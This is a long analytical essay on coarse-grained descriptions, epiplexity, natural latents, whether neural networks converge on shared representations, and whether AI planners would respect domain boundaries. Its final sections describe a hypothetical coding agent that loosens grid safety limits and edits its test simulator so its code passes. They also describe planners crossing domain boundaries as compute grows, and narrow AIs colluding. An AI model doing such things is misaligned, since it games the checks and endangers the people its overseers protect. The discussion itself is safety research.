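4. Check whether the middle block's new symbol depends only on the three old symbols. If it doesn't, try another sorting or another N.

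A sorting that passes is exactly closed, and the symbols follow a new rule of their own.

The method worked for 240 of the 256 rules. Twelve of the 16 failures were the random-looking rules 30, 45 and 106 and their symmetrical versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether these rules have no such description or whether finding one would take more computing power than they had.

Rule 146, which also produces random-looking rows, is one of the successes. Each block of three cells gets the symbol 1 only if all three are on. The symbols then follow rule 128, under which a 1 stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. This works because under rule 146, three neighbouring cells can all be on only if, one tick earlier, the five cells centred on the same place were all on. A solid stretch of 300 cells therefore loses one cell at each end per tick and disappears after 150 ticks. We can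 calculate this by dividing its length by two, without calculating the disordered cells around it.

The sorting discards differences that affect later cells. As with the stockbroker's finger movements, two starting rows can produce different cells at every later tick even though their symbols always match. But the symbols give little information. If each cell starts on or off at random, only one block in 512 has the symbol 1 after three ticks, and the coarse description soon contains almost no 1s.

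Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. It can carry out any computation that a computer can, yet they found a sorting that turns it into rule 0, under which every symbol becomes 0 after one step. The sorting gives the symbol 1 only to the block 01010, which rule 110 never produces. So the coarse description predicts only that this block will not appear again, which is correct. *Prediction* describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" under coarse-graining, which greatly overstates the result.

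Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an irreducible system with a less trivial simplification. Each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and the coarse description ignores the letters. This proves that such a simplification is possible in principle, but the two automata are unrelated, much like the halves of a trout-turkey. The experiment shows that micro-level irreducibility doesn't rule out a predictable macro-level description, but not that irreducible systems usually have a useful one.

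### Learning with a limited budget

Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that a predictor that has to learn the laws from experience is also limited because raw observations never recur, which leaves it no repeated cases to learn from. Someone who sees 30 images a second for 80 years sees about 76 billion images. If each image consists of just 100 dots, each randomly black or white, the chance that even one pair is identical is about two in a billion. Li concludes that a finite agent has to group its observations.

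Li's calculation is sound, but grouping isn't the only solution. A row of 64 random cells hardly ever recurs, but each combination of three neighbouring cells recurs constantly, so a learner could discover an automaton's rule by looking at small parts of the row, without using macro-level variables. Working out the distant future from that rule still takes computing time.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of structure that depends on this time. It is a two-part code whose model has to run within a set number of steps, T. Among the programs that assign probabilities to the possible data and run within this limit, they choose the program P that minimises

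|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data X given the program. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure available to an observer with that budget. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to that observer.

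Suppose a good pseudo-random generator turns a secret 256-bit number into a million bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity K is small, because a program can reproduce it from the generator and the secret number. But a predictor with modest computing power can't distinguish the output from coin tosses. For that predictor, the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits and the epiplexity is almost zero. We would ordinarily judge that such data contain no pattern, and these two values fit that judgement better than K does. An earlier measure, V-entropy, also depends on which predictors we allow, but it measures only the unpredictable part and ignores the work of finding a good predictor.

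Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity from how much neural networks learned during training. In one experiment, the networks had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 ticks later.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Random-looking | High | Low |
| 54 | Partly ordered, partly disordered | Medium | High |

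The ranking is sensible, but the measured values differ from those the definition gives. Updating 64 cells 48 times takes 3,072 applications of the rule, far less computation than running a neural network. A short program can therefore predict all three automata perfectly within any budget large enough for the networks, so all three have almost no epiplexity and no entropy under the definition. The experiment measures how much structure a network learns from examples, which depends on the kind of learner as well as its budget.

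### Whether more computing reveals or dissolves structure

In a second experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the row 64 ticks ahead directly with networks that also wrote out intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the networks that wrote out 16 rows suddenly gave the shorter one, and epiplexity dropped sharply.

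The researchers think that the one-jump networks learned about gliders and their collisions, while the others found the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. This is plausible given the measurements, although a network could also have learned shortcuts unrelated to gliders.

The Game of Life history that grew from a hundred cells is similar. The list of gliders is its best description only for a computer that lacks the computing resources to run the rule from the start.

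Finzi and colleagues expect more computing to reveal more structure in natural data. Using typical figures for language models, they calculate that when the amount of computing, T, is modest, epiplexity grows in proportion to T^0.19, so ten times as much computing reveals about 55% more structure. The growth eventually levels off for a fixed set of data. They allow that an observer who could simulate the basic laws of physics might find a much simpler program, but they think no physical observer would have enough computing to run that simulation.

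A better reason to expect the structure in natural data to remain is the amount of information needed to replace it. The simple program for rule 54 worked because the networks received the complete starting row. To replace a description of a storm in the same way, a computer would need the state of every molecule at some earlier time, and that list would be much longer than any record of the storm. More computing makes a macro-level pattern unnecessary only if someone also has the complete starting state, and it shortens the description only if that state can be described briefly.

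### Limits that a better algorithm could remove

Much of the theory of bounded predictors assumes that certain problems are hard, and such assumptions can fail. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes-or-no values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Many hardness results for other problems relied on the hypothesis and have lost that support.

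No one has settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method for 3-SAT can take less than exponential time and still not be quick in this sense.

Finzi and colleagues' theorems about pseudo-random data assume that one-way functions, which are quick to calculate but hard to reverse, exist. The refutation doesn't disprove this assumption, but if P equals NP, there are no such functions, and a predictor could quickly find structure in data that seemed random.

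| Limit | Basis | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The world can't store a snapshot of the box | Present technology | More storage |
| Nobody can follow every air molecule for a second | Chaos and quantum mechanics | Different laws of physics |
| A kilogram can't exceed 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second | Quantum mechanics and relativity | Different laws of physics |
| No predictor can answer every question about its own answers | Logic | Nothing |
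| Pseudo-random data are random for a quick predictor | Assumed hardness | A better algorithm |

The case for macro-level patterns should therefore rest on the limits to measurement. No algorithm can recover digits that nobody measured, so a proof that P equals NP would not help anyone follow the molecules in a room. It would instead make patterns easier to find. Suppose we want the shortest program that prints a given record within a million steps. Anyone can check a proposed program by running it, so if P equals NP, the shortest one can also be found in polynomial time.

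## Whether different predictors find the same patterns

Limits on measurement force a physical predictor to use macro-level variables, but don't determine which ones. Even the chain of four states had two closed groupings, only one of which was useful. Gładziejewski argues that people build their everyday picture of the world by extracting compressible patterns from sensory data. A predictor with different senses or different computing power might extract different patterns from the same storm.

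The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2020, implies that this should be uncommon. It holds that most of the detail in a physical system has no effect on anything far away, and that the rest fits into a short summary. Many kinds of minds, human and artificial, should then end up using roughly the same summaries. This is a conjecture about the world, so no proof could establish all of it. But in *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about one part of it, namely when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's.

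### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations. In a model of coin tosses, for example, the tosses are observations and the coin's bias is a latent variable. Suppose Alice and Bob both model two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every possible observation. Their models could still contain completely different latent variables.

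The theorem uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Mediation is a kind of screening off between two parts of the world instead of between two levels of description. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

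Suppose that Alice's variable and Bob's variable both satisfy mediation. If Alice's also satisfies redundancy, then it is a function of Bob's. The exact case has a short proof. Alice can calculate her variable from X₁ or from X₂, and the two results always agree. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are also independent. Two quantities that always agree can be independent only if neither varies, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

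Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable is a function of the other, like Fahrenheit and Celsius in Davidson's comparison.

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the failures in bits. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's variable that can remain after someone sees only one of the two parts. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Bob's variable. For someone who knows Bob's variable, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most

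ε_med + 2ε_red.

In their worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the procedure. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair, so ε_red is only 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

### A gas in two halves

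The temperature of a gas is a standard example of a natural latent and shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a thin partition divides a box into halves with 10²² molecules each, and the walls keep both halves at the same unknown temperature, near 300 kelvin. Once we know the temperature, the velocities in one half carry no information about those in the other, so mediation holds. The average kinetic energy in either half gives the temperature with a relative error of √(2/(3 × 10²²)), or about 2.4 billionths of a degree at 300 kelvin.

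The exact temperature still fails redundancy, because it has infinitely many digits and half a box gives only about the first eleven. Alice can fix this by rounding. But if she rounds too much, mediation fails instead, because the two halves still share the digits she dropped.

| Alice's variable | Uncertainty left after seeing one half | Information the halves still share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact temperature | No limit | 0 bits |
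| Temperature to the nearest 25 billionths of a degree | About 0.3 bits | About 1.1 bits |
| Temperature to the nearest thousandth of a degree | Less than 0.00001 bits | About 16 bits |

The middle row is a reasonable compromise. If the temperature could lie anywhere in a range of 100 degrees, stating it that precisely takes about 32 bits. If Alice and Bob both round this way but put the boundaries between values in different places, someone who knows Bob's value is uncertain about Alice's by at most about 1.6 bits.

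Temperature does much better than a count of the molecules whose distance from the left wall is a prime number of nanometres. Nobody can work out that count for the left half by examining the right half, beyond a rough estimate from the number of molecules. Alice therefore has no guarantee that Bob's model contains the count. This is a better reason to prefer temperature than the fact that people own thermometers.

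### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that natural latents exist in any particular domain. In the four-state chain that crosses to the other block with probability 0.1 per tick, let X₁ be the state now, X₂ the state one tick later, and Λ the current block. Λ satisfies mediation exactly, and X₁ determines it, but X₂ leaves 0.47 of its one bit uncertain. If the crossing probability were 0.001, the uncertainty would fall to 0.011 bits. Simon's nearly decomposable systems are therefore good places to look for natural latents, but how much of the world is nearly decomposable is an empirical question.

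The theorem also doesn't show that a system will use a natural latent where one exists. Bob's latent variable might be a list of every velocity in the left half of the box. The temperature is a function of that list, but Bob may never calculate it, and the function might not be practical to calculate. If Bob's model stored the temperature in encrypted form, Alice's variable would still be a function of his, but she couldn't read it without the key. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. This is plausible for a bounded predictor, but the argument is informal and not part of the proof.

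Finally, Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and agree on how to divide the world into those two parts. Dennett's case of Ella fails the first requirement, because Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Redundancy probably fails as well. If Ella's attitude to suicide were a natural latent, a colleague who saw her only at work and a friend who saw her only at home could each work it out. Dennett supposes that years of behaviour support both accounts, so no part of the record shows which is right. The theorem is compatible with Dennett's claim that there can be two equally real patterns, but it suggests that temperature and Ella's beliefs are different kinds of case.

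### The same orbits in two sets of variables

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and decades later Isaac Newton explained them with forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits well has also learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems recorded as lists of positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new solar systems.

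The researchers then retrained the network briefly to output the gravitational force on each planet. A few examples should have been enough if it already represented the orbits in Newton's terms, but its answers were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit those answers found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was run on the answers of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

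Part of this failure may come from the data. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the mass hardly affects its orbit. A planet like Jupiter moves its sun by about 0.005 astronomical units, roughly a third of the width of the bins Vafa and colleagues used for positions. The network may therefore have had no way to learn the masses, and a formula-fitting program will find some formula for almost any set of errors.

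The team found a clearer case in Othello, where networks learned from lists of moves without seeing a board. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves. But when the researchers retrained them on small new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. That grouping is enough to determine which moves are legal now, but two boards in the same group can allow different moves a turn later, so the macro-level description the networks tended to use isn't closed.

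In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit result partly to how the network received positions. Each bin was a separate symbol, and the input didn't indicate which symbols stood for neighbouring places. They trained new transformers on positions given as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions each network received. Then they looked for directions in the network's internal activity that tracked forces or the shape of the ellipse. The table gives the share of the variation that the best direction accounted for.

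| Positions visible to the network | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

The networks given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because fitting a long curve averages out noise. Liu and colleagues say these networks failed to find the mechanism. But gravity had the same strength in all these orbits, so anyone who knows a planet's position and velocity can calculate both the force and the ellipse. The two sets of variables can therefore be translated into each other as fully as the theorem could require. The networks differed in which set was easy to read off, and that depended on how much history they were given.

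These experiments show that a system can predict accurately on one task without using the variables a physicist would choose. They provide little evidence about a system that has to predict orbits, tides and falling stones together. Newton's variables save far more effort there than ellipses do, so a stronger system with more varied tasks would benefit from finding them. The method is also limited because researchers can only search for variables they have already thought of.

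### Weather forecasts without the fluid equations

Learned weather models use the variables of a theory that people worked out, even though they predict without the theory. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, describes the atmosphere at about a million grid points, with 227 numbers at each point for quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity. It predicts the next description from two earlier ones six hours apart, and nobody programmed the fluid equations into it. Each description is still a macro-level one, with 236 million numbers for roughly 10^44 molecules.

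DeepMind has also built a learned model that forecasts the path and strength of hurricanes. Both are macro-level variables, and neither human forecasters nor AI models predict them by tracking molecules.

This supports the claim that bounded predictors need macro-level variables, but it is weak evidence that they converge on the same ones. Meteorologists chose the variables in GraphCast's training data. They also produced those data by combining measurements with a conventional simulation, so the fluid equations had already shaped the data.

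Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, propose a stricter standard. They want evidence that a neural network has formed new coarse-grained variables internally, as well as performing well. A good test for weather would be to train one network on satellite images and another on ground-station readings, then check whether both had formed a variable for, say, the pressure at the centre of a storm.

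### Images and captions

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues ran a test of roughly this kind on networks that learn from images and networks that learn from text. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten other images that a vision network placed nearest to it and the ten other captions that a language network placed nearest to its caption. The two lists overlapped more as the language networks improved.

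*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with one pair of networks. In a collection of 1,024 images and captions, only about 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. The average fell to 0.08 when the collection grew to 15 million. With more candidates available, the vision network might pick a car in the same pose, while the language network picks a caption about the same model of car. Agreement stayed steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection.

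A theory of natural latents would predict much of this. If X₁ is an image and X₂ is its caption, both usually determine that the subject is a car, but only the image determines the exact pose, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a language network to represent the pose. However, Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving between 100 and 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision networks. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the whole gap. But these tests compare distances and neighbours, whereas the theorem guarantees only that some function connects the variables, so two networks could contain the same information about cars and still arrange the cars differently.

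How much the networks share depends heavily on how one measures it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that larger networks can score higher by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that the captions no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of networks, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole table of similarities between items. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall layout.

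*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixed up two differences, because shared neighbours are local and also ignore exact distances. The researchers therefore built a measure that covers the whole collection but still ignores exact distances. For each model, they linked all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two models had in common. This measure also rose with ability, but requiring distances to match weakened the trend both locally and across the whole collection.

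But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of those shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They also found that the correction for chance can remove a trend when it uses the best match between layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the similarity in overall layout still rose with the size of the language model. It is therefore unsettled whether networks converge on a common overall layout, and the safest conclusion is that they share broad categories. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in the 15-million-item test to its finer scale. Scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept much more of their agreement there.

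Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones depart from the original trend, doing better on tests of reasoning and knowledge without becoming more similar to the vision network. However, they used the same vision network throughout, and a better one might have allowed more agreement.

Even full convergence wouldn't prove that the shared patterns belong to the world, because networks that learn from the same internet also learn the same accidental patterns from it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It calls for a stronger criterion of what a representation is about, because otherwise a spurious correlation can be mistaken for a real one.

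Different predictors can have similar representations because they have all lost the same details. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, some of which take chemical formulas as text and others the positions of atoms in space. On materials similar to their training data, the models that predicted energies more accurately also had representations more similar to the best model's. But on molecules unlike their training data, nearly all the models had similar representations that contained little information. By one measure of overall similarity, the representations were more alike on these molecules than on the familiar materials. A test of convergence therefore also has to check that the shared variables predict something.

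### Chess concepts that people lacked

DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, with no human games in its training data. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still calculate many human chess concepts accurately from the network's internal activity. The network began to represent many of these concepts at about the same time as its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. Shared culture can't explain why AlphaZero's concepts match human ones, although people and AlphaZero do share the rules of chess and the aim of winning.

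Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and searched its internal activity for a direction that scored higher at every position in the preferred one. Of the directions that met this condition, they chose the one that involved the least of the network. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another network learn and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

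They then showed examples to four leading grandmasters. In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying such examples, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

This is encouraging evidence that people can acquire some of a superhuman system's concepts. But four people is a small sample, and choosing the same moves doesn't prove that the grandmasters formed the same concept. More importantly, Schut and colleagues discarded every concept they couldn't teach to another network, so their success doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

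Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tried to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in four of its 18 layers. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but was typically 50 to 65% by the fifteenth. Accuracy fell further when they trained their detectors on ordinary chess and tested them on a variant with shuffled starting positions. For example, one method's accuracy at detecting knights on strong, protected squares dropped from 84% to 72%.

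Lomasov and colleagues infer that the network's processing becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. A more mundane explanation is possible. The early layers still contain something close to the board, so a detector can extract the concepts whether or not the network uses them. Later layers may discard information no longer needed to choose a move, including concepts the network has already used.

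Chess is a favourable case for shared concepts because every player sees the same board and pursues the same result. AlphaZero shares many human chess concepts, but this gives little idea of how many concepts a superhuman system that forecasts markets would share with us, since that system may have data and goals that people lack.

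## What this means for the domain boundaries an AI planner would respect

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, but it only chooses moves. Some people hope to confine AI systems with more practical jobs in a similar way, so that one could run a power grid and another could design medicines, each far better than people can, without acting outside its domain. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) sets out this hope for the superintelligence team at Microsoft AI. Suleyman expects superintelligences built for specific domains to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges", and says nobody has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that an unlimited one is safe.

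The hope depends on domain boundaries, which divide areas of activity whose effects on each other are supposed to be weak enough to ignore. AlphaZero is an unusually easy case, though some of Suleyman's examples are close to it. A system that diagnoses a disease from a written case has an output almost as narrow as a chess move. But Suleyman also wants AI to help produce cheap clean energy by improving batteries, power grids, water systems, factories and supply chains. Although that is nominally one domain, it has strong links to most of the economy.

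### Representing, relying on and staying within a boundary

Suppose an AI planner, which chooses actions by predicting their results, schedules surgery at a hospital with the goal of shortening waiting times. It *represents* the boundary between scheduling and local politics if it has separate variables for the two. It *relies on* the boundary if it leaves politics out of its calculations because its effects are usually too small to justify the computation. It *stays within* the boundary if it doesn't try to influence an election, even after calculating that a different mayor would pay for another operating theatre.

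A planner can stay within its domain without representing the boundary, as a thermostat does. It can also represent the boundary well without staying inside it, just as a burglar who knows where a bank's walls are thick and thin can use that knowledge to break in.

Real patterns bear on what a planner represents and relies on. If hospital scheduling is nearly closed, a planner with limited computing power will benefit from treating it separately. If the boundary also corresponds to a natural latent, people and the planner are more likely to have concepts of it that translate into each other. That would help people tell the planner where to stop, but it wouldn't give the planner a reason to stop there. The reason has to come from the planner's goals or from constraints on its choices, unless it has no means of acting outside the boundary.

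A planner that relies on a boundary to limit its search can look like one that respects the boundary, since a planner that never considers elections won't deliberately interfere in one. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no decisions inside the domain and ten outside. The inside decisions allow 1,024 plans, and all twenty together allow about a million. A planner that can evaluate 10,000 plans could check every plan inside the domain but only 1% of the full set, so it has a good reason to ignore the outside. A planner that can evaluate ten million plans could check the full set, so it no longer has that reason. Real planners don't list every option like this, but they lose their restraint in the same way once they have enough computing power.

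### Why a boundary might hold

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people might safely operate an AI agent if its abilities are narrow enough to keep the risk of losing control sufficiently small. Developers could train such an agent on limited data for a single task. They could also restrict its actions to one domain, such as driving a car or running a robot that tests drugs. The paper also proposes using a separate AI without goals of its own to predict whether each action could cause harm.

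Safety engineers already use boundaries in this way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes claims that a system is safe only under stated conditions. In one example, the conditions are that the system receives only text from internal sources and that only authorised employees use the system. Another type of claim requires the system to detect when it is outside the tested conditions, and then to stop, reduce its functions or hand over to a person.

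There is also a physical argument for boundaries. Even a strong planner can't make a weak interaction strong by thinking about it, and it can't use an effect across a boundary, however large, if it can't predict the effect's direction. For example, waving an arm may change next month's weather, but nobody could use this to make it rain on a chosen day, because that would require far more precise measurements than physics allows.

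### A small push that continues

However, some effects across a boundary are small, predictable and able to accumulate. Let a be a quantity that a planner controls inside its domain and b a quantity outside it, and suppose that

b(t+1) = 0.9 b(t) + 0.01 a(t).

At each tick, b keeps 90% of its value and gains 1% of a. If a is +1 or −1 at random, most of its contributions cancel out, and b fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.023. If the planner keeps a at 1, b rises until the 10% it loses at each tick equals the 0.01 it gains, at b = 0.1.

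The difference is larger when b changes more slowly. The table holds the link at 0.01 and varies only how much of its value b keeps.

| Share of b kept at each tick | Standard deviation with random inputs | Final value with a constant input of 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 0.22 | 10 | 45 |

An engineer who recorded b for years while a varied at random might conclude from the second row that a could never matter much, since b would almost never go beyond 0.3. Yet a constant input no larger than the random ones moves b to 1. It takes about 230 ticks to get nine tenths of the way there. (A constant push is best here because b simply decays. If b swung back and forth like a pendulum, pushes timed to match the swing would work better.)

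A boundary can therefore be adequate for prediction but not for control. Suppose b keeps 99% of its value each tick and also receives its own random disturbances, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per tick. Ignoring a when predicting b one tick ahead raises the typical error from 0.1 to 0.1005, or half a percent, so the description of b is closed at any reasonable tolerance. But a planner that holds a at 1 shifts b's average by more than the standard deviation of b's ordinary fluctuations, which is about 0.7.

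There is no contradiction, because a test of closure covers a stated range of conditions, and the recorded data contained no long runs of constant input. A new planner that can choose the input *a* takes the system outside that range.

If the planner varies a at random and watches b, it needs about 400 ticks to tell with reasonable confidence which way a pushes b (an estimate two standard errors from zero). A link ten times weaker takes 40,000 ticks, because the data needed grow with the inverse square of the link's strength. Very weak links are therefore hard to find by experiment, and extra computing can't replace the missing observations. However, a planner that already knows from physics or economics how a affects b doesn't need the experiment.

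Several planners acting together could also make a weak link matter. If 10,000 planners each push b up or down at random, their combined push is typically about 100 times that of one planner, but if they all push the same way, it is 10,000 times. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that narrow AIs might collude. Collusion is one reason a test of a single narrow system could miss the danger.

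### A circuit with disconnected parts that mattered

In two electronics experiments, a search process used effects that the designers' description left out. Both experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, not a planner. The algorithm tests a population of designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose connections a computer can change. The algorithm could use a ten-by-ten corner of the chip, whose settings took 1,800 bits, and the circuit had no clock or outside components for timing the signal. A cell passes a signal on in a few billionths of a second, while the slower tone repeats every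 thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm scored each design by running it on the real chip and measuring how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It tested 50 designs in each of 5,000 generations, about a quarter of a million tests, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

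Engineers describe such a chip in terms of zeros and ones, but its cells are groups of transistors with continuously varying voltages. The evolved circuit used this continuous behaviour. Thompson then fixed the output of as many cells as possible without harming performance, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the hundred. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing the value of one of them severely damaged performance, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything.

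Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gives electromagnetic coupling as the explanation, which is more definite than Thompson's account. But Thompson's paper did establish that the circuit depended on something missing from the diagram of connections.

Billions of chips reliably follow the digital description, so it is more than a convenience. They follow it because engineers divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and avoid many connections to "make digital logic a valid model of the system's behaviour". The description is nearly closed for the circuits that engineers allow themselves to build, but Thompson's algorithm also searched the circuits they rule out.

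The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range it had experienced during evolution, but made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another design from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance. *Evolution in Materio* reports that later researchers evolved a tone discriminator in a physical material instead of a chip, though not every attempt succeeded.

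### A radio that nobody asked for

In the second experiment, the algorithm used an effect from outside the circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Since random connections hardly ever produce an oscillator, Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

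Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which they picked up through the circuit board's metal tracks, and these signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. In many circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

Other circuits from the same line of work depended on the laboratory less dramatically. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because it gave current a path to ground. Others stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of evolution may exploit any physical property that can influence the circuit.

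The algorithm only kept whatever scored well. It didn't represent a boundary between the circuit and the room, so it couldn't rely on one or decide to cross it. This is evidence that boundaries in a designer's description don't constrain a search that runs on real equipment, but it is much weaker evidence about what a planner could work out in advance. The working oscillators didn't oscillate in simulation, even though the simulation included the small unintended capacitances the researchers expected in the real circuit. A planner with only this simulation would have missed the effects that made the circuits work, however much computing it had.

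### Optimising a slightly wrong goal

The radio also shows what can happen when the reward differs slightly from the intended goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that such a mismatch becomes catastrophic when an AI is capable enough. They consider agents that receive a fixed score for outcomes, regardless of how they achieve them. Under the conditions of their proof, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. Similarly, in the two-variable example, random inputs hardly moved b, while a chosen one moved it a long way.

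In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on how few outages occur and whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading passes a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a huge blackout rises. An agent that took random actions would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

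Their theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about people's preferences that the score must contain to be safe:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D is how far the required safety level exceeds what people could expect if the agent optimised an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues think the minimum is impractically large, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a safe score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

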